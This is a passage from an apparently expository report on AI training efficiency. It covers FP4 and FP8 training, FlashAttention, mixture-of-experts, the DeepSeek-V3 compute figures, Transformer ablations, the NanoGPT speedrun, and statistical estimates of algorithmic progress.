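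In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained on a trillion tokens. The final gap to bfloat16 was just under 1.2% for an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and just under 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. When they put every large layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, although a similar recipe had worked in short runs on small models. The ranking of recipes took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and the weaker ones often looked better at first.

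The largest 4-bit run with published details trained NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For a 16-bit comparison, NVIDIA branched off the run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch for 74 billion tokens in bfloat16, rather than training a second model from scratch. On average, the 4-bit loss was less than 0.4% above that of the branches. The gap to a model trained entirely in 16-bit may be larger, since each branch started from weights already trained in FP4, and two of the three gaps were still growing when the branches ended.

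Even 0.4% matters at this scale, because by the Chinchilla formula a model of this size would lose that much if it trained on 28% fewer tokens. By that estimate, a 4-bit operation in this run contributed roughly 0.7 times as much as a 16-bit operation, and the 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP achieved about as much as 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP would have in bfloat16. Short formats therefore make operations cheaper but slightly reduce what a fixed number of them can achieve. A raw total does not show this difference, because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations whether the numbers have 4 bits or 32. Neither the formula of six operations per parameter per token nor a legal threshold stated in operations adjusts for the format.

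### From peak speed to useful speed

Judged by peak chip speeds, the time saved easily outweighs these losses. NVIDIA lists peak FP4 speeds of four times the bfloat16 peak for its GB200 chips and six times for its GB300 chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports the speed of actual training on a Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters and up to 160 billion tokens. In the table below, the second-to-last column uses the Chinchilla formula to convert each loss gap into the factor by which a bfloat16 run could have cut its data and still reached the same loss. The last column divides the gain in speed by that factor.

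| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to bfloat16 | Loss gap | Equivalent loss of data | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 18,800 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.39-fold | 1.06 |
| The same, last four blocks in bfloat16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.24-fold | 1.16 |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.66-fold | 1.19 |

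MXFP4 is a simpler format with larger blocks and coarser scaling factors. On these figures, a fourfold or greater advantage in peak speed became at most a twofold advantage in measured speed, and a gain of less than 20% after accounting for the higher loss. The conversion is rough because the formula describes different text, and because Hu found that the recipes ranked differently on benchmarks than on training loss. Better recipes would improve the result. If the loss gap were as small as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, most of the speed gain would remain.

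Much of the speed is lost in the work between multiplications. Before each multiplication, the chip finds the largest number in every block, calculates the scaling factors and packs the 4-bit values. The forward and backward passes also use the same matrix in different arrangements. If separate programs carry out these steps, each one sends 16-bit intermediate results through memory. Hu merged the steps, which made training about a third faster than with NVIDIA's software on the same chip.

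### Algorithms that keep parallel chips busy

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM process a text one token at a time because each step needs the result of the previous one. In training, a Transformer can process all positions at once because its attention layers give each position direct access to the earlier ones. With a batch of 64 texts of 4,096 tokens each, an LSTM's recurrent weights process 64 inputs at a time, in 4,096 sequential steps. A Transformer can pass all 262,144 inputs through each layer together. Chips built around large matrix multiplications therefore spend much more of their time on useful work with Transformers than with recurrent networks.

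This may be an example of what *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes, where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, even if a rival is just as good or better. The paper's main historical case is deep learning, most of whose components existed by the end of the 1980s. The processors of the time were badly suited to matrix multiplication, and the field advanced rapidly only after researchers repurposed graphics chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. By contrast, capsule networks, which were designed to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

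Hooker expects specialised chips to make the problem worse, because a chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop and designers prefer operations with an assured market. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text that could lose out because the hardware is optimised for Transformers.

But Transformers are also more efficient when the comparison excludes hardware speed. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours and found that a modern Transformer was 8 to 29 times as efficient as an LSTM. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts the gain from the Transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. If Transformers had succeeded only because they kept chips busy, they would have no such advantage per operation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) raises a different objection,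 that researchers can influence hardware design rather than simply accept it.

The objection based on operation counts is strong for Transformers, but it doesn't refute all of Hooker's argument. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so researchers without fast parallel chips would have seen much less of it. The objection also doesn't apply to ideas that nobody has tried at scale because they run too slowly. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

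The number of chips also affects which optimiser works best. The 128 TPUs that Wen and colleagues used reached full speed only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per chip. At the same amount per chip, 32,768 chips would need batches of about 100 million tokens. In NVIDIA's tests, Muon and SOAP stayed efficient at that batch size while AdamW got worse. Developers can reduce the batch by splitting the model across chips, but that requires more communication between them. A developer may therefore gain little from Muon when training on a hundred chips for a long time, but could gain much more by spending the same budget on many thousands of chips for a few weeks.

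### Moving less data

FlashAttention saves time while leaving the number of operations about the same. In ordinary attention, the chip calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to memory, reads them back to turn them into weights that add up to 1, then writes the weights and reads them back. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one attention head (a layer has many) has 16.8 million scores, which take up 34 megabytes at 16 bits each. Writing and reading both the scores and the weights moves 134 megabytes. Moving that much data would take Google's Ironwood chip at least 18 microseconds, while the matrix multiplications for a head of typical size would take about 4 microseconds at peak speed.

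FlashAttention instead works through the scores in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast internal memory. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum to correct the results from earlier blocks as new ones arrive, so the full table of scores never goes to the main memory. The minimum traffic falls to about 4 megabytes of inputs and outputs. The result is the same apart from rounding. Because the scores are not saved, the chip recalculates them in the backward pass, which slightly increases the number of operations.

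FlashAttention lets a developer with a fixed number of chip-hours train a better model, but it doesn't directly help one with a fixed number of operations. Josephson's team measured a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 from combining FlashAttention with two changes to the architecture. If compute is measured in operations, the whole gain must come from the architectural changes. The indirect benefit of FlashAttention can still be large. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the main value of many model improvements, including FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts, was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

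Mixture-of-experts models save operations, but they need fast links between chips. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Only the selected experts add to the operation count, but memory has to hold all of them. In a large model the experts do not fit on one chip, so at each expert layer every token's data must travel to the chips that hold its selected experts and back.

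Zhao and colleagues calculated how long this takes when DeepSeek-V3 generates text, if each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Sending the data out and back takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second, and 6.7 microseconds over NVIDIA's fastest links at 900 gigabytes a second. These times limit each user to 67 and 1,200 tokens a second respectively. The figures are theoretical and apply to running the model, but training involves the same kind of traffic in both the forward and backward passes.

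### The DeepSeek-V3 run

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules. The connections between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, instead of the H100's 900. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any token, because each token uses eight of the 256 experts in each expert layer, plus one that all tokens share.

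The slow links between servers influenced the architecture. They are about four times slower than the links within a server, and a token's data would have to cross them eight times if its eight experts were on eight different servers. DeepSeek placed the experts in eight groups, one per server, and restricted the router to at most four groups per token. The data now crosses between servers at most four times, and the faster internal links carry it to the individual experts. This constraint exists only because of the hardware, so a developer with better links might have chosen a different model.

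DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one part of a batch while exchanging data for another. Even so, communication occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor cores. DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8. The H800 adds up FP8 products with limited precision, so DeepSeek accumulated them more precisely and gave small groups of numbers their own scaling factors.

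Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, with 19.9 seconds per update. That makes about 63 million tokens per batch, or 31,000 per GPU. The GPUs were idle for about two seconds of each update while they waited for other stages of the model. The wait depends mainly on the number of stages, so it would take up a larger share of each update with smaller batches. At the measured speed, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, nearly all of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for the full training.

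The usual formula, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Including these, Zhao and colleagues get about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. A common convention also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses, and would raise the total to about 4.2 × 10^24. Utilisation was 39% without those extra comparisons and 44% with them. Both percentages are relative to the bfloat16 peak, although much of the work ran in FP8. They would be half as large relative to the FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

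Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by comparison, is an ordinary model in which every parameter is active. Simon Willison's blog post *deepseek v3* reports that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, while DeepSeek-V3 is well below it on any of the three counts.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
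|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11 |
| Training compute by formula (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3's saving in chip-hours relative to Llama matches its saving in operations. FP8 could in principle have doubled the speed of each GPU, but DeepSeek-V3 achieved no more operations per GPU-hour than Llama did in 16 bits on the better-connected H100. This is probably partly because FP8 and careful scheduling only made up for the slow links between its GPUs and the extra communication that experts require.

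The elevenfold difference is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the two models also differed in their data and later training. Llama's developers could also have trained a smaller model more efficiently with the same tokens. Josephson credits DeepSeek's result to the combination of a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and low-precision training. DeepSeek tested its techniques on smaller models but combined them in a single full-size run, which cannot show how much each contributed.

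### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Suppose a new chip performs three times as many operations per dollar as an old one, and a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same loss. It is tempting to conclude that a dollar now buys six times as much effective compute. That would be correct if the algorithm ran as efficiently on the new chip as the old algorithm did, and if its gain were the same at the larger scale. What a developer actually gets is

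gain per dollar = (operations per dollar with the new pair / operations per dollar with the old pair) × compute-equivalent gain at the new scale

where a pair is an algorithm together with the chip that runs it. If the new algorithm keeps the new chip only three quarters as busy, the sixfold gain falls to 4.5. If the chip owes its speed to a format in which each operation is worth 0.8 of a 16-bit operation, it falls to 3.6. But if the algorithm's own gain rises from two to three at the larger scale, the total goes back up to 5.4.

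Multiplying the separate gains from the algorithm and the chip can overstate their combined gain. For DeepSeek-V3, multiplying the elevenfold saving in operations by FP8's twofold advantage in peak speed would predict a 22-fold saving in GPU-hours over Llama, twice the actual figure. Separate tests can also understate the combined gain, because an LSTM would leave most of a modern accelerator's capacity unused and a Transformer with a tiny budget would show little of its advantage. A direct test would have to train the old and the new algorithm on both the old and the new chip, with settings tuned for each of the four combinations.

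## Retraining old methods to explain past progress

Comparisons between current optimisers measure what a developer could gain by switching. To find out where the gains of the past decade came from, researchers rebuild old training recipes and measure how much compute they need. Most of these experiments are ablations, in which a researcher puts one old component back into a modern model, retrains it and records how much compute it needs to reach a chosen loss. Dividing that amount by the compute the unaltered modern model needs to reach the same loss gives the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

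Both versions train on the same data, so the measured gain from better methods does not include any gain from better text. But the old method must also reach the target performance, which limits these experiments to targets it can reach with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in an early study of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained whole networks rather than swapping components. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

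| Network | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain in seven years means that the required compute halved every 16 months. Using the original form of Moore's law, Hernandez and Brown estimate that chips improved 11-fold over the same period.

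Most of this gain did not come from better optimisers. Hernandez and Brown trained the networks using SGD with momentum, and got the figures for EfficientNet from its developers. They credit the gain to batch normalisation, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers), sparser layers, automated architecture search and a better match between the size of the network and the task.

The exact gain depends on training details. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy only when the learning rate dropped sharply after 30 passes, so Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly instead. This often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

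Hernandez and Brown did not measure each component's contribution, which can be difficult to isolate. For example, when they removed batch normalisation from ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all. Taken literally, the result implies an infinite gain from batch normalisation, although AlexNet had learned well enough without it.

### What each refinement of the Transformer contributed

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on language models to explain progress between 2012 and 2023. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and tuned the learning rate for each version. Their target was a loss of 5.3, equivalent to a perplexity of 200, which is very poor by current standards.

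| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

By comparison, AdamW's gain over SGD on a model of this size was 1.67, so the optimiser mattered more than most of these refinements.

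Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four components at once (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) to get a model much like the original Transformer of 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this "retro" model, but it was measured at only 1.33 times. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains predicts 21.7 times the efficiency, but the measured figure was 7.9.

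They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did originally, because the parts around it no longer suit it. Ablating components one at a time would then count some of the same loss more than once. The size of the effect is uncertain because the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. The shortfall for the four refinements could therefore be much smaller than it looks.

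Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found almost no shortfall in another set of ablations, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 updates each. The 3.5-fold gain that Josephson reported from FlashAttention and two architectural changes comes from this work.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
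|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three, measured together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| All three, by multiplication | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the combined gain was within about 6% of the product of the individual gains. Whether gains multiply therefore seems to depend on which components a researcher combines, and no single correction factor works for every combination.

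Sanderson and colleagues distinguish innovations that help at every scale, such as the first three, from those that help mainly at large scale, such as the last two. Their data support this distinction only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sparse attention also ended with a lower loss than the baseline on the larger model (3.42 against 3.54), so by their own definition its gain should be at least 1, not 0.96.

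### Gains that grow with compute

Small refinements with constant gains cannot explain a decade of progress. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their 7.9-fold gain by rough figures from other studies: two for mixture-of-experts models, three for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The total is a 76-fold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published results.

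The missing progress could come from changes that help more as compute grows. To look for such changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to about 20 million. These runs produced the scaling exponents given earlier, which were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The other scale-dependent change was how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase data at least as fast as model size. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla formula gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens. A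 run balanced by the Chinchilla formula could match the 50-billion-parameter model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. By the same formulas, rebalancing reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each share of the total gain, which is equivalent to counting doublings.

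| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The factor of 2.6 is about what the four Transformer refinements would give when combined with a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts. For a small budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in chips expected from Moore's law over ten years. Developers who could afford large runs therefore got most of the benefit from progress in algorithms.

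These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and 10^25 FLOP is about 770 times larger again. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. If the curves must match the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that condition, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the curves no longer fit the experiments. Even the narrower range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, so the experiments cannot rule it out. In nearly all of these cases, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress.

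The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a bigger concern, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues tried alternatives, a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size, and dropout, which older LSTM recipes relied on, raised its loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But the training texts were only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's gradients reached back only 32 tokens, which may have disadvantaged it.

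Treating the other refinements as constant is also an approximation. If the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, their combined gain would rise from 1.33 to about 2.7 between 10^15 FLOP and the 2023 budget. The figure for mixture-of-experts may also be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both estimates, the gain keeps growing with compute. If either is right, the true share of scale-dependent changes is higher than 88%.

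### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

When a gain depends on scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on the method that researchers choose as their baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same Transformer recipe for three years with a growing budget, and each year's model matches what an LSTM could do with 10^17, 10^18 and then 10^19 FLOP. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 29-fold in the first year, the measured exponents make it 55-fold in the second and 105-fold in the third. Efficiency nearly doubles each year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't change when measured against the previous year's Transformer, because the recipe is the same.

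Gundlach's series of mixture-of-experts models, which gains 63% a year against the LSTM but nothing against an ordinary Transformer, behaves in the same way. Against a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, its gain again grows with the budget. (If the gain from mixture-of-experts does grow with compute, the comparison with the ordinary Transformer would show some progress too.)

An annual rate of progress therefore means little without its baseline and the growth in compute behind it. Developers can use a rate measured against an LSTM to see how far they have moved from the methods of 2012, but not to predict how much less compute next year's model will need to match this year's.

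### Better models and better data

Patel and Han, in their September 2026 experiment, varied both the model recipe and the training text, which the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues had kept fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained all 49 combinations at one budget and some at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

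At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer model recipes a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han estimate that changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate figures would give. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but this does not mean that the compute savings multiply.

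The large gain from data may not hold for other tests or for larger models. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test ordinary English prose. Small models also benefit more from carefully selected data because they can absorb less. A large model trained on a strictly filtered dataset would have to repeat the same text many times, and Patel and Han think it may do better with more text of lower average quality.

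They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think its main value is in making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Improvements such as better normalisation and initialisation allow larger runs before these problems occur. Small runs show little of this benefit because they would have worked without the improvements. The 3.7-fold gain includes the effect of changes to optimisers but does not separate it from the effect of the rest of each training recipe.

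### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that records improvements as people make them. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. They may change almost anything except the training text. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) lists each record and the changes that produced it. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes in early 2025, and the text needed fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. By autumn 2025 the record was 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In June 2026 Wang (2026) reported a time of 77 seconds, 35 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

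According to the blogger varunneal, speedrun contestants also developed the optimiser Muon, which the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, later adopted. The first record set with Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of 1.26 times. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) put the speedup at 1.35 times.

Those figures compare Muon with AdamW on an early version of the model. For a cleaner comparison, flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* trained almost the same modern Transformer with each optimiser and tuned both. Adam took 10 minutes 15 seconds and Muon took 6 minutes 7 seconds, so Muon was 1.68 times as fast. However, only the Adam version shared weights between the input and output layers, and only the Muon version limited the size of its output scores. Even the Adam version was 4.4 times as fast as the original 45-minute run, so changes to the architecture,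 tuning and software contributed much more than Muon did.

A separate track of the contest isolates the optimiser better. It fixes the model and the data and counts only the updates needed, though contestants can also change the initialisation and settings such as the learning rate. The company Prime Intellect let AI agents compete for two weeks. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the count to 2,930 updates, against a human record of 2,990 at the time. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but none of their own new ideas worked. The company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a later human record of 2,600 and a best AI result of 2,726, compared with a baseline of 3,290. The later human record is a 1.27-fold saving in updates over the baseline. Some of these optimisers need more computation per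 update, so the saving in time could be smaller.

Most of the main contest's speedup came from using fewer operations. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each record. On these estimates, running the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, although the starting software was already well optimised. He spreads the total gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.61-fold a year. He derives a similar rate, 1.58-fold a year, from his team's retraining experiments for budgets of about 10^18 FLOP. But the contest and its baseline both date from 2024, so the 1.61-fold rate depends heavily on treating the starting recipe as one from 2019.

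Some of the gain is also specific to the contest. Contestants have tuned one small model for one target, and Jordan accepts that some of their methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. When he scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. The cost fell 2.5-fold, whereas the small model's record at the time was already more than three times as fast as the first run.

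### The share due to optimisers

Better optimisers probably account directly for only one or two of the roughly twelve doublings in efficiency over the decade. The 3,360-fold total excludes them because every model used to calculate it, including the LSTM, was trained with AdamW. Including AdamW's 1.67-fold gain over SGD raises the total to about 5,600-fold, or 12.5 doublings. AdamW accounts for 0.7 of these, or 6%. If Muon adds a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, optimisers' share rises to between 10% and 13%. That range is slightly too high, because the total leaves out other advances since 2023.

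The share also depends on the training budget and batch size. With a budget of 10^16 FLOP, where the other changes give only a 20-fold gain, AdamW's share would be about 15%. With the largest batches in Srećković's experiments, Adam was about seven times as efficient as SGD, and a gain of that size would make its share 19%. But SGD may be the wrong baseline, because many of the best LSTMs used RMSProp, which dates from 2012 and already scaled each parameter's step separately. Adam's gain over RMSProp would be smaller than its gain over SGD.

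Percentages cannot properly divide credit between two inventions that depend on each other. Without Adam or a similar optimiser, developers could not have trained Transformers efficiently in the large batches that big clusters need, and would have missed much of the 352-fold gain listed for the Transformer in the table.

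## Estimates from released models and from laboratories' own records

Retraining experiments cover only the methods that researchers choose to rebuild, at budgets a research group can afford. Released models reflect every change developers made, at the largest budgets anyone has used. But developers rarely train a full-size model both with and without an improvement, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets.

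### Fitting a trend to published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a Chinchilla-style law with one extra factor for parameters and another for data:

L = E + A / (q_N × N)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

These factors work like the ρ_N and ρ_D that Volkova and colleagues used to compare optimisers, but the baseline is the methods of a reference year instead of AdamW. The 2024 study assumed that both factors grow exponentially:

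q_N = e^(a × t) and q_D = e^(b × t)

where t is the number of years since the reference year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute-equivalent gain grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

These rates come from comparing models of different sizes from the same year, to see how much the loss falls with scale, and models of similar size from different years, to see how much it falls as methods improve. If one year's improvement in methods lowers the loss as much as tripling the compute would, the gain is threefold a year.

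The study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold gain each year, usually rounded to three, and the interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The figure excludes the effect of faster chips, which let developers train larger models on more text, because the formula already accounts for model size and the amount of text through N and D.

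### Selection bias

The formula assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers this implausible, because it would mean that a leading laboratory's methods are no better than a university group's. Such differences distort the estimates mainly if they are related to the size of a run. They probably are, because developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use.

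Estimates of how loss falls with more data can be wrong when the quality of the text is unknown. Suppose that loss depends only on data and is proportional to (q × D)^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens and q is their quality. At equal quality, ten times as many tokens halve the loss. In the same year, developer A trains on 100 billion tokens and developer B on a trillion, but A prepares its text so well that each token counts double. B then has only five times as much effective data, and its loss is 38% lower than A's instead of 50% lower. A researcher who knows the token counts but not the quality of the text will infer an exponent of 0.21 instead of 0.30.

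The error carries over to the yearly trend. Suppose datasets triple each year and methods improve 1.5-fold, which together lower the loss by 36% a year. A researcher using an exponent of 0.21 would attribute only a 21% fall to the larger datasets and the rest to better methods. The researcher would therefore estimate that methods improve 2.9-fold a year, when the true figure is 1.5-fold.

If B had been the one with the better text, the estimated exponent would have been too high and the estimated yearly gain too low. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a firm whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data. Simulations with the 2024 study's dataset sizes and dates set true progress at 45% a year. A correlation of −0.5 between dataset size and the quality of methods raised the estimate to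 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated developers differ from one another.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed, which rules out selection, give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study got about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high, and the required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

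Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways. The 2024 study attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset. Errors elsewhere in the formula may also have contributed, since Volkova and colleagues found that very different exponents can fit the same runs almost equally well. In any case, a halving time of six years is hard to reconcile with the retraining experiments. The small models that Patel and Han retrained improved 1.57-fold a year, which is equivalent to a halving time of 18 months.

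One remedy is to look for events that changed developers' budgets but not their methods. A sudden chip shortage might qualify, but export controls probably would not, because DeepSeek responded to the slower links between its chips by changing its model's architecture.

### From loss to capability scores

The 2024 study measured pretraining loss, so it left out the effects of everything developers do to a model afterwards. Scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, do reflect those later stages. But a single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because almost every model fails it at first and almost every model passes it later.

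Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this problem by linking many benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Their formula is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50%. The scale starts at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, for which α_b is 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

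The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It included neither dates nor training compute, so the scale had no built-in trend. The capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate gains in training efficiency. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

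A single number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can therefore move up the scale by training their models for the kinds of task found in benchmarks, without becoming more efficient in general.

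### Catching up with existing models

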